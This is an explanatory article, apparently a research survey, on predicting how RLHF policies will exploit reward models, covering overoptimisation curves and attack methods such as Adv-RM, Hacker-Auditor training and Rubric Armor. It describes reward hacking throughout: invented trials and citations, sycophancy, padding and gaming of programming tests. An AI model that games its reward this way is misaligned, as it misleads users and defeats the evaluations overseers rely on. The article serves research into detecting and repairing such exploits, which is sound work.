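# Predicting how a policy will exploit a reward model from the reward model alone

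## Reward models, optimisation and what a forecast would have to say

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly a person would rate the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use a reward model to train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. Because the scores contain errors, the policy tends to learn habits that raise its score without improving its answers. An exploit is a kind of response that the reward model scores above its true quality and that a policy can learn to produce.

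Researchers have begun to ask whether they can identify the exploits by examining the reward model before anyone trains a policy against it. One reason is that training takes a lot of compute. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a single training run at hundreds of GPU-hours, and notes that teams who repair a reward model learn whether the repair worked only after such a run.

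*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people judge outputs sampled from an existing model. Developers then fit a reward model that imitates those judgements, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher. The starting policy is the policy before that adjustment, usually a language model that has already learned from human-written demonstrations.

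The example throughout is an exploit in which the policy invents supporting detail, which the reward model overrates. The reward model gives responses higher scores for names, dates, figures and citations, whether or not they refer to anything real.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Suppose a user asks whether a herbal tea lowers blood pressure. Response A says the evidence is thin. Response B cites a made-up trial of 312 patients that found a clear drop. An annotator who has two minutes and can't look up the trial picks B, and the pair enters the training data as "B over A".

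The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. The model assumes that

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the network means choosing parameters that make the preferences in the data as probable as possible, by maximising the average logarithm of this expression over all pairs, with the preferred response as B. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small "head" that produces a number. If the head is linear, the score is a weighted sum of the features the network extracts from the text, and fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression on the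 difference between the two responses' features.

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. A forecaster has to compare the scores of responses to the same prompt.

The other consequence, which matters more for exploits, is that the average covers only pairs that somebody compared, so it does not constrain the score of a response unlike any of them. The reward model scores such a response by generalising from the training pairs. If the more detailed response usually won in those pairs, the weights on "detail" will be positive, and they will apply equally to kinds of detail that no annotator saw.

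The mistake about the tea could therefore have arisen in two ways. The annotators may have been fooled, which happens easily. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Or the annotators may have checked everything carefully, but on pairs in which the details happened to be true. The reward model then learns to favour detail, but has no examples from which to learn that the details must also be true.

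*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formalises the untested region in a deliberately simple model, where each response has an independent, normally distributed true quality. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best estimate for any other response remains the overall mean. A real reward model is useful because it generalises from one response to another, but on unfamiliar text it does not fall back on the mean and instead returns whatever score its features add up to.

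### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-N, which samples N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any parameters. If one answer in fifty to the tea question contains an invented trial, a batch of 100 samples will include at least one such answer 87% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer above the rest, the user receives it.

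Researchers measure how far such a procedure moves the policy from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's responses of log(new probability / starting probability). It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-N, the usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. The distance grows slowly because best-of-N only selects among responses the starting policy already produces.

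The other way is to train the policy itself, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes many small updates. Developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting policy, and so maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy),

where β sets the size of the charge. This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt x and response y,

optimal policy(y | x) ∝ starting policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

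To see why, let the tilted policy be the right-hand side divided by its total Z, so that it sums to one. The objective can then be written as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to the tilted policy. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are the same, so the tilted policy maximises the objective.

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers contain an invented trial, and these answers score 1 point higher than all the others. With β = 0.25, the formula multiplies their odds by exp(4), about 55, which raises their share to 36%. With β = 0.1 the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and nearly every answer contains an invented trial. The exponential factor comes from the reward model, but the other factor, the starting policy's probability for each answer, has to come from somewhere else.

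Training runs may not reach this optimum. Wang and colleagues raised the reward for headers and lists and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy at three values of β. A fourfold increase in β cut the final change in formatting by about half, whereas the formula implies a cut of three quarters. The exponential is therefore a safer guide to which responses training favours, and how strongly, than to how the finished policy will behave.

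### Gold rewards and the overoptimisation curves

Telling whether optimisation has gone too far requires judgements of true quality, and collecting enough of them from humans is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward, as true quality, a substitution that later work has largely adopted. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

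The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and then fell. The stage at which the reward model's score goes on rising while true quality stalls or falls is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for two fitted coefficients, the gold score followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

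The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the curve bends down. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-N peak at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). The peak for reinforcement learning is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach its peak, so a KL figure such as 10 nats is not very informative unless the method is also given.

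The fall in true quality points to a systematic error in the proxy. Suppose a proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the real gain from selecting for high scores would then be a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, and quality would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to out-of-distribution responses, which are unlike those the reward model was trained on. Among these responses, a regularity that held in the training pairs stops holding. They give the example of length, which may go with quality among ordinary answers but not among very long ones. This explanation also fits invented detail.

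The curves have held up reasonably well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced them qualitatively with open models, in some experiments flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure. A quadratic in d fitted about as well.

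The curves are a forecast in one respect, because Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000. But a and b were fitted to gold scores, and a forecaster who had a gold reward would have little need of a forecast. The proxy's own scores can't replace the gold scores, because they keep rising after the gold score peaks, and the attempt to fit a formula to them failed. The curves also describe how much quality is lost, but not what the policy does to lose it. A drop of half a standard deviation in the gold score could come from invented trials, padding or flattery.

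The size of the training data, at least, is something a forecaster can know. In the bare model of Aouad and colleagues, no policy that stays within K nats of the starting policy can gain more than

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

in true quality, where σ is the spread of quality, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain did grow about as the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M reached 0.990 there, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Locating each peak again took the gold scores.

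Another limit, which matters for the tea example, is that the gold reward is correct by definition. If annotators fall for invented trials and the gold model has learned from those annotators, a policy whose answers are full of invented trials will show a rising gold curve. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people want as the main thing their set-up leaves out.

### What a forecast has to state

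A forecast of exploitation is a claim, fixed before training, that can be checked against the trained policy. It predicts up to three things: which exploit the policy will learn, on which prompts, and after how much optimisation. In the example, a complete forecast might be that the policy will cite nonexistent studies in more than half of its answers to medical and legal questions before PPO has moved it 20 nats, and will hardly ever do so in arithmetic.

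A forecast can correctly identify an exploit but be wrong about which prompts will elicit it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a single-author preprint from industry, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to language models taken from different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. The models fabricated citations in 4.8% of cases before post-training (the stage that includes RLHF) and in 56.7% after it. Naboulsi had also predicted, in a preregistered plan, that the increase would concentrate where fabrication was most tempting, but it did not.

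A forecaster faces a similar gap when testing a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. The reward model's errors ultimately matter on the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the optimised policy produces, but nobody can sample from that before training. An average over the audit set can also hide a large error that occurs only on, for example, medical questions.

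When exploitation begins also depends on how the policy is trained. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. Its experiments used programming tasks with loopholes in the automatic tests, not a learned reward model. With the reward and the starting policy fixed, changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of samples per prompt shifted the onset considerably. A higher initial rate of exploitation did not reliably bring an earlier onset. These results probably carry over to learned reward models. If they do, onset can't be predicted from the reward model alone, and a forecast of it has to be conditional on a training recipe.

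### What "from the reward model alone" may include

The phrase covers several levels of access, which allow quite different methods.

| The forecaster has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Scores only | Score any text; compare a response with an edited copy; search for text that scores high |
| Weights and activations | Follow gradients towards higher scores; examine the features behind a score |
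| Retrained copies | See where reward models fitted to the same data give different scores |
| Samples from the starting policy | Estimate how often each kind of response occurs before training |
| Earlier training runs | Learn how fast exploits spread under a given recipe |

Only the first three rows can reasonably count as "alone", and even they stretch the word a little. Retraining needs the preference data and the training recipe as well as the finished model. Coste and colleagues, for instance, built their ensembles by training five copies that differed only in random seed. A forecaster who has only scores still has to find text to score. A person or a language model must think of inventing a trial before the scores can show that the reward model favours it.

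The last two rows include information from outside the reward model, and the most exact forecasts to date rely on it. Wang and colleagues predict what a policy will do when a developer changes its reward model. They sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from the current policy, score them with the old and new reward models, and compute how strongly each feature of a response, such as its length, varies with the change in score, so their method requires access to the policy. Deng and colleagues fit a simulator to ten training runs of a small model and use it to predict runs of a model nearly seven times larger. Successful forecasts that use this extra information are not evidence that scores alone would have been enough.

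### Scoring a forecast

When the forecast is a list of exploits, the natural measures are the share of predicted exploits that appear in the trained policy and the share of the policy's learned exploits that were predicted. Suppose a forecaster names five exploits for the reward model in the example, and a search of the trained policy finds six, three of which were on the list. The two shares are then 3/5 and 3/6.

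Both figures can make a forecast look better than it is. Many reward models are known to overrate length and heavy formatting, so a forecaster can list these and often be right without examining the reward model. The fair comparison is with a forecaster who lists such well-known exploits every time. The second share also counts only the exploits found by searching the trained policy, so it doesn't fall when the forecaster and the search both miss one.

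Forecasts that rank reward models or features call for a rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient is 1 when the predicted and observed orders agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The coefficient means little unless it is reported with the period of training it covers. Wang and colleagues ranked six edited reward models by how much each would change the gap between proxy and gold reward. The coefficient was 0.94 between steps 20 and 30 of training, but −0.77 between steps 160 and 200. Six models is also a small sample.

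Timing forecasts are judged by the error in onset, usually the difference between the predicted and observed median step as a fraction of the observed one. Chance variation between repeated runs of one recipe limits how small this error can get. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five others, the error was 23.5%, compared with 11.3% for their simulator. A sound forecast may therefore miss a single run's onset by a fifth, and it makes more sense to predict a range of onsets than one step.

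All of these measures assume that the reward model caused the behaviour that appeared. That assumption is doubtful for fabricated citations. Naboulsi trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the sources existed, and it scored the output of post-trained models higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. We would expect this if reward had taught the models to fabricate, but a model that has only learned to follow instructions will also produce citations, real or not, when a user asks for them. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward was the cause is "possibly, but not proven".

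Testing whether the reward caused a behaviour requires an experiment that changes the reward. Wang and colleagues compare every run with a second run trained against a placebo, which is a retrained reward model that values the features in question just as the original did. For invented details, the equivalent would be to train two policies in the same way, one against the original reward model and one against a copy that gives no credit for such details, and to count the forecast as correct only if invention grows faster under the original.

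## Searching for bad responses that score high

Adversarial search automates a forecaster's choice of which texts to score. A program generates candidate responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses the scores to generate candidates that score higher. A person or another model then has to check which of the high-scoring responses are bad.

That check is necessary because a high score is not evidence of an error. A search on the herbal tea question might return a careful summary of the evidence as easily as an answer with an invented trial. Most methods therefore maximise something besides the score, to steer the search away from good answers. They also need to keep the text plausible, because a response that no policy would write is of little use in a forecast.

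### An early method for simulated agents

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, set out to find errors in a reward model before anyone deployed an agent that relied on it. Their agents moved through simulated environments, such as a car-racing game, so the search looked for trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of texts. The method, ReQueST, first records random behaviour and fits a model p that estimates how probable any trajectory is. An optimiser then constructs a trajectory τ that maximises

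J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is the quantity of interest and λ sets how much realism counts. A user labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, the program retrains the reward model on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

J takes four forms, and the program builds a separate trajectory for each. When J is the predicted reward, the trajectory shows behaviour that the reward model scores as ideal. If the user labels that behaviour bad, the search has found an exploit. When J is the negative of the predicted reward, the user sees what the reward model scores as unsafe and can correct that too. The other two forms measure disagreement within an ensemble and distance from earlier training examples. They produce trajectories on which the reward model has had little training, whether or not it scores them highly.

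Choosing λ involves a trade-off that recurs in every later method. At λ = 0, the optimiser may produce trajectories that the user can't interpret and no agent would encounter. If λ is large, the search covers only ordinary behaviour and finds nothing new.

In a navigation task, ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one. Reward models built with earlier methods detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the users in these experiments were simulated and had access to the true reward, so checking whether high-scoring behaviour was actually bad took no human effort and was always accurate.

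### Searching over tokens

A search for text responses runs over sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments in a model's fixed vocabulary. The simplest search scores every token as a complete one-token response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 scores a second, this takes less than two minutes. It ranks all one-token responses to one prompt, and nobody has to guess which words the reward model might overrate. But the 10 billion two-token responses would take almost four months to score at the same speed, and a one-token response is too short to contain an invented trial.

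For longer responses, a program can start from an existing text, change one token at a time, and keep the changes that raise the score. A forecaster with access to the weights can speed this up with gradients, which estimate how a small shift in the vector that represents a token would change the score. A token can only be swapped for another, not shifted slightly, so the program uses the gradients to shortlist replacements and then scores each one. Without the weights, the program has to try replacements, such as synonyms, and check their scores.

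This kind of search can also probe how extreme the scores become, which affects how well a KL penalty works. Suppose a share q of the starting policy's responses score at least s points above the average. A policy that moves a small fraction ε of its probability onto those responses gains at least ε × s in average reward, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ε × log(1/q). Each nat of KL therefore buys at least

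s / log(1/q)

points of reward. If scores follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, log(1/q) grows roughly as s²/2, so this return shrinks as s rises and the most extreme responses aren't worth reaching. A heavy tail reverses this. If q = 1/s², for example, log(1/q) is only 2 log s, and at s = 1,000 each nat buys at least 72 points. A policy could then earn an enormous reward while staying so close to the starting policy that its answers were hardly any better, a failure that researchers call catastrophic Goodhart.

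Ordinary sampling can't establish which case holds, because 10,000 samples reveal little about responses rarer than one in 10,000. A token search can reach much rarer ones, though finding no extreme scores doesn't prove that there are none. The formula also depends on q as well as s, so the forecaster has to know how probable high-scoring responses are under the starting policy, and the reward model doesn't contain that information.

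Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, directly measured how likely the starting policy was to write attack texts. They ran three word-substitution attacks on a reward model for programming and other technical questions. The attacks reliably produced altered answers that outscored the originals, but these answers had an average log-probability of −9.2 to −9.9 per token under the starting policy. At −9.2, the policy would typically choose each token about once in 10,000 times. Flawed answers averaged −1.8, or about once in six times, when the researchers asked GPT-4 to write them, and −3.1 when they borrowed answers to similar questions.

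Over a 50-token answer, the difference between −9.2 and −1.8 per token adds up to about 370 nats. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, the attack text would need a reward 37 points higher than the more natural flawed answer's to become as common. A lead of 3 points already implies a 95% preference, so a list of such texts is a poor guide to what training will produce. However, the calculation covers only one exact text, and a policy could still learn to write garbled text in general if the reward model favoured all of it.

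Another result in the same work supports this. Lu and colleagues multiplied the size of each scoring mistake by the probability that the policy would write the response, and used the totals to choose which fifth of the prompts to drop from training. This improved the trained policy, most when the totals were based on GPT-4's flawed answers and least when they were based on word-substitution attacks.

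Another drawback of substituting words is that it often leaves the answer's meaning intact. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) tested TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. On 19% of test prompts, it produced a pair of responses that the reward model and the gold reward ranked in opposite orders. It never succeeded when the response's gold score also had to be far below the starting policy's average. Presumably, many of the altered answers were odd to read but not much worse as answers.

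### Letting the reward model steer the writing

A search can stay closer to natural text if a language model proposes each token and the reward model only helps to choose among the proposals. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use this idea in a method called REFORM. To find bad responses that score high, they first train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it writes the kind of response that annotators rejected. At each position this policy proposes its k most probable next tokens, and the program picks the one that maximises

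r(prompt, text so far + token) + α log π(token | prompt, text so far),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the reversed policy's probability and α sets how much fluency counts. A finished response counts as a failure of the reward model if it outscores the response that annotators preferred for the same prompt.

The method works without reinforcement learning against the reward model, but it requires many scores. With ten proposals per position, a 200-token response takes 2,000. These scores are only a rough guide, because the reward model was trained on complete responses and is used here to score incomplete ones.

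REFORM can also search for good responses that score low, by using a policy trained on the original labels and choosing low-scoring tokens. Such errors may discourage a policy from giving good answers, but they are not exploits. Pathmanathan and Huang tested both kinds of search on two safety datasets, using Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the responses were good or bad as intended. REFORM was better than both random edits and asking a language model to vary listed attributes at finding good responses that score low. It did only about as well as the simpler methods at finding bad responses that score high, which is what a forecaster needs.

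Reversing the labels also limits which exploits the search can reach. If annotators picked the answer with the invented trial, a policy trained on the reversed labels learns to avoid such answers, so it will seldom propose tokens that lead to one. When the search succeeds, it returns only examples, and someone still has to read them and work out what they have in common to make a forecast such as "the policy will invent trials".

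### Training a policy to attack

Bukharin and colleagues go further and train a language model to produce the bad responses. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models: the target, with score R₁, and a second one, with score R₂. Both are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt x, the threshold T(x) is the average target score of the starting policy's responses. The attacking policy's reward for a response y is

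R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x),

and otherwise R₁(x, y) minus a constant large enough to make the result worse than any response that clears the threshold. The second reward model stands in for true quality. A response that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low is probably one that the target has misjudged.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ between 8 and 12, so the second score counts about ten times as much as the first. In practice, the attack looks for the response that the second model scores lowest among those that the target scores above average. With λ = 10, a garbled answer about the tea with R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = −3 would give the attacker a reward of 30.5. An answer with an invented trial might have R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1.5, because both models learned to score detail highly, and its reward would be −13. The attacker will therefore learn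 to write garbled answers, while an ordinary policy trained on R₁ would get a higher reward for inventing trials.

The method works very well as an attack. In an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and 8-billion-parameter proxies, it found a response for every test prompt that the proxy scored above average and the gold model scored far below average. Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three publicly available reward models that had scored well on a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher than an alternative but the judge preferred the alternative.

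| Reward model attacked | Success according to human annotators | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from 50 pairs for each method, so they are uncertain by several points. Both parts of the attacker's reward were essential. In the experiment with a gold reward, the success rate under the strict test was 93% on training prompts, but it fell to 16% when the two scores had equal weight and to zero without the threshold.

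The three reward models had different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron favored long texts with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron favored text without punctuation. Attacks developed for one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. A forecaster who listed the same well-known exploits for every reward model would have missed all three weaknesses, which is a good reason to examine the particular model in use.

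An ordinary policy may not learn these habits. Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies in the usual way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. In the gold-reward experiment, such a policy's responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting, and fewer than 10% met even the looser definition of a successful attack. Against the three public models, human annotators judged 18% to 24% of the overtrained policies' responses to be successful attacks. The attacking policy therefore exposes far worse errors than ordinary training does, partly because it is rewarded for them. Its responses need only an above-average score to clear the threshold, whereas a policy trained to maximise the score may find different responses that score higher.

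Adv-RM also takes a lot of compute. Training the attacker took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, as long as training an ordinary policy, so a developer who wants only to know what one policy will do could train that policy instead. The attack is worth the compute mainly when the developer wants to find and repair severe errors. After two rounds of attack and retraining, it no longer found any severe errors, although it would have missed any error that both reward models shared, even in the first round.

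### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with a detector that learns alongside the attacker. The attacker, which they call the Hacker, is a language model that PPO trains to maximise

R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y) − β × KL(Hacker, starting policy).

R is the score from the reward model, which stays fixed. A is the output of the Auditor, a small network that estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. With λ = 0.5, a response loses 0.05 points if the Auditor gives it a 90% probability of being good, and 2.3 points if the Auditor gives it 1%. This penalty trains the Hacker to find exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet recognise, while the KL term keeps its text plausible.

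The Auditor does not read the response itself. Its input is the reward model's activations in the layer just before the score, on the theory that these contain information that a single number discards. To train it, Beigi and colleagues needed examples of exploits, and they couldn't simply use everything the Hacker wrote, because a good answer also scores high and passes the Auditor. They therefore rated each of the Hacker's responses by

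(1 − C) × G.

G is how much the Hacker's response outscores the one that annotators preferred, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, both in activation space. It is 1 when the two directions are the same. A high product means that the Hacker's response scores better than the preferred one but differs from the rejected one in an unusual way.

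For the invented trial, this rating depends on whether the annotators were fooled. If they were, the direction from rejected to preferred responses already points towards invented detail. A Hacker response with three invented trials might then have C = 0.95 and G = 2, for a rating of only 0.1, while a garbled response with C = 0.2 and G = 1 would get 0.8. The Auditor would learn to flag the garbled response and not the invented trials. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that such exploits, and errors in the preference data generally, may need other methods.

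Within those limits, the activations seem informative. In a test with 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model's averages for the two groups were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, which read the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21. However, the Auditor may partly have learned to tell the sources of the responses apart, because its positive training examples came from the same pool as the genuine responses and its negative examples came from the Hacker.

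A tougher test used genuine responses with an unusually low C and exploits with an unusually high C. The Auditor still ranked a random genuine response above a random exploit 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result makes it unlikely that the Auditor was only measuring C, but doesn't rule out that the Auditor recognised the Hacker's writing.

The cross-domain results matter more for forecasting. Beigi and colleagues studied sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), excessive length, and the gaming of tests in programming tasks. Training a Hacker to game programming tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36% to 59%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of test-gaming from 4% to 28%. If this holds up, a policy can acquire bad habits on prompts where the reward model never rewarded them. Searching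 for the reward model's errors on the training prompts would not reveal these habits, because they depend on how the policy generalises.

The Auditor transferred less evenly between types of exploit. Its ranking accuracy was 75% to 77% when it was trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse. Transfer to or from programming gave only 55% to 62%, not much better than guessing. A detector trained on known exploits may therefore miss an exploit of a different kind.

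The Hacker resembles an ordinary policy much more than Adv-RM's attacker does. It starts from the same initial policy and trains with PPO against the same score, with a KL penalty. Its exploits are therefore probably a better guide to what a trained policy will do, but for the same reason, using a Hacker is closer to running the training than to predicting its result without training. The three exploits were also chosen in advance, so the experiments don't show that a Hacker would find one nobody had thought of.

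### Attacking a rubric

Some developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria written for each prompt. A language model called the verifier checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is the fraction of criteria that the response passes. Rubrics can be easier to attack than a neural network's score because the attacker can read them. If the rubric for the tea question requires "evidence from a clinical trial" but doesn't say that the trial must exist, the attacker can see that a response could cite an invented one.

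*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of attack. A language model uses the prompt and the rubric to write a response that should pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect. The verifier then grades the response. If it gets full marks, a separate judge, which is given the response and the alleged defect but not the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, the attack succeeds, and another model revises the rubric so that the response fails. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

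One example response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the response received full marks. The text is much more natural than anything a token search is likely to find, and it comes with a description of the defect that a forecaster could use directly.

The experiments also show why it helps to write out the bad response instead of only imagining it. Yang and colleagues measured how often each rubric gave the better of two responses a higher score. Rubrics that a language model wrote in one step were right 70.1% of the time. When the attacker only described possible defects, and the repair relied on those descriptions, accuracy rose to 71.7%. The full method, with written responses and a judge, reached 77.1%. A language model's list of suspected weaknesses is the easiest forecast to produce, but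 it was apparently much less reliable than weaknesses demonstrated on actual responses. However, the experiments measured accuracy on existing pairs, not the share of predicted exploits that a policy went on to learn.

More than half of the searches ended because three rounds in a row produced no accepted revision. The rubric may have become sound, or this attacker may just have failed to find the remaining weaknesses. A policy produces far more responses in training than an attacker does in seven rounds, so it may find a weakness that the attacker missed.

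### Confirming that a hit is bad

All of these methods need a source of judgement other than the reward model they examine. That source is correct by definition in the gold-reward experiments but fallible elsewhere, and the measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on which judge is used. For Adv-RM's attacks on the Llama-Nemotron model, the rate was 83% with human annotators as judges and 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language-model judges, which would make the true rate higher than the rate measured with those judges.

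Judges can also overcount errors. In TextFooler attacks on the Skywork model, human annotators counted 20% of the attacks as successes, while Llama 405B counted 2% and DeepSeek-R1 counted 56%. If the annotators were right, DeepSeek-R1 rejected many altered answers that were no worse than the alternatives. A forecaster who relied on it would have reported nearly three times as many reward model errors as the annotators found.

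Researchers can manage with fewer judgements by making responses that are bad by construction. Lu and colleagues paired questions with answers to different questions, which are almost certain to be worse than the right ones. When Pathmanathan and Huang repaired their reward model, they assumed that responses from the reversed policy were bad and used them as training data without a further check. This approach covers only the kinds of bad responses that somebody knows how to produce on demand.

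A judge should also be independent of the system under attack, and independence is a matter of degree. RubricArmor's judge isn't given the rubric, so it can't just repeat the verifier's verdict, but it runs on the same language model as the attacker and may share its factual gaps. If neither can determine whether a trial exists, the attacker may cite an invented one without detecting the error, leaving the judge no defect to confirm. Yang and colleagues list judge errors as a limitation because a mistaken verdict leads to a mistaken revision of the rubric.

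A judge reliable enough to confirm every hit takes too much effort per response to use as the reward in training. In the training runs that Yang and colleagues describe, each update of the policy used 128 prompts with eight responses each, so the reward had to be computed 1,024 times per update. A search may leave only a few hundred hits to check in total, so a developer can put much more effort into each one. For an answer about herbal tea, that could include having someone look up the trial.

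## Testing a reward model for biases that can be named

Adversarial search produces examples, and a forecaster still has to generalise from them. Other audits start with a hypothesis, such as "the reward model prefers answers with redundant spaces", and test whether it is true. If it is, the forecaster can use it to word a prediction about the policy.

### Counterfactual pairs

If a reward model gives a higher average score to answers that contain an invented trial than to answers that don't, this doesn't show that it favours invented trials. The answers with an invented trial probably differ in other ways too. They may be longer or more confident, and either difference could have raised the score.

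A counterfactual pair gets around this problem. It consists of two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. For the tea question, an auditor could take an answer that cites no trial, ask a language model to add a made-up one and change nothing else, and score both versions. Repeating this over many prompts x gives

bias strength = average of [r(x, response with the attribute) − r(x, response without it)].

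Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use this definition in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A positive strength is not in itself an error, so they also have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge the same pairs. They count an attribute as a bias only if its strength is positive and the judge prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time.

The weak point is the rewriting, because a language model that adds jargon to an answer may also tidy its grammar, and the score change then mixes the two effects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) address this by rewriting twice. A language model adds the jargon, then removes it in a second rewrite, and the auditor compares the two versions. Both have been through the language model, so the effect of the tidying should largely cancel out.

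Wang and colleagues instead use three rewriting models from different companies and check whether they agree. The score changes from any two rewriters correlated at only about 0.5. For one candidate bias, long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas, the three rewriters gave strengths of +6.4, +0.3 and +1.0, so an auditor with only the first rewriter would have reported a large bias.

Using too few pairs can mislead just as badly. In one of their tests, 240 pairs gave a bias strength of 1.39 with a 95% margin of 0.31, which implies that individual score changes had a standard deviation of about 2.4. With five pairs, the margin would be about 3, and the average would have the wrong sign roughly one time in ten. Dividing the average by the standard deviation, a common measure of effect size, can make the problem worse. The true ratio here is about 0.6, but three pairs with changes of 1.0, 1.1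 and 1.2 would give a ratio of 11.

Reward models also use different scales. When Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored the same benchmark with several reward models in *One Bias After Another*, the average gap between good and bad responses was 10.7 points for one model and 2.8 for another. A 1-point bias is therefore about a tenth of the gap for the first model and over a third for the second.

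### Letting a language model propose the biases

A counterfactual pair can only test an attribute that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues used a language model to propose attributes. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and generated user prompts for each. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

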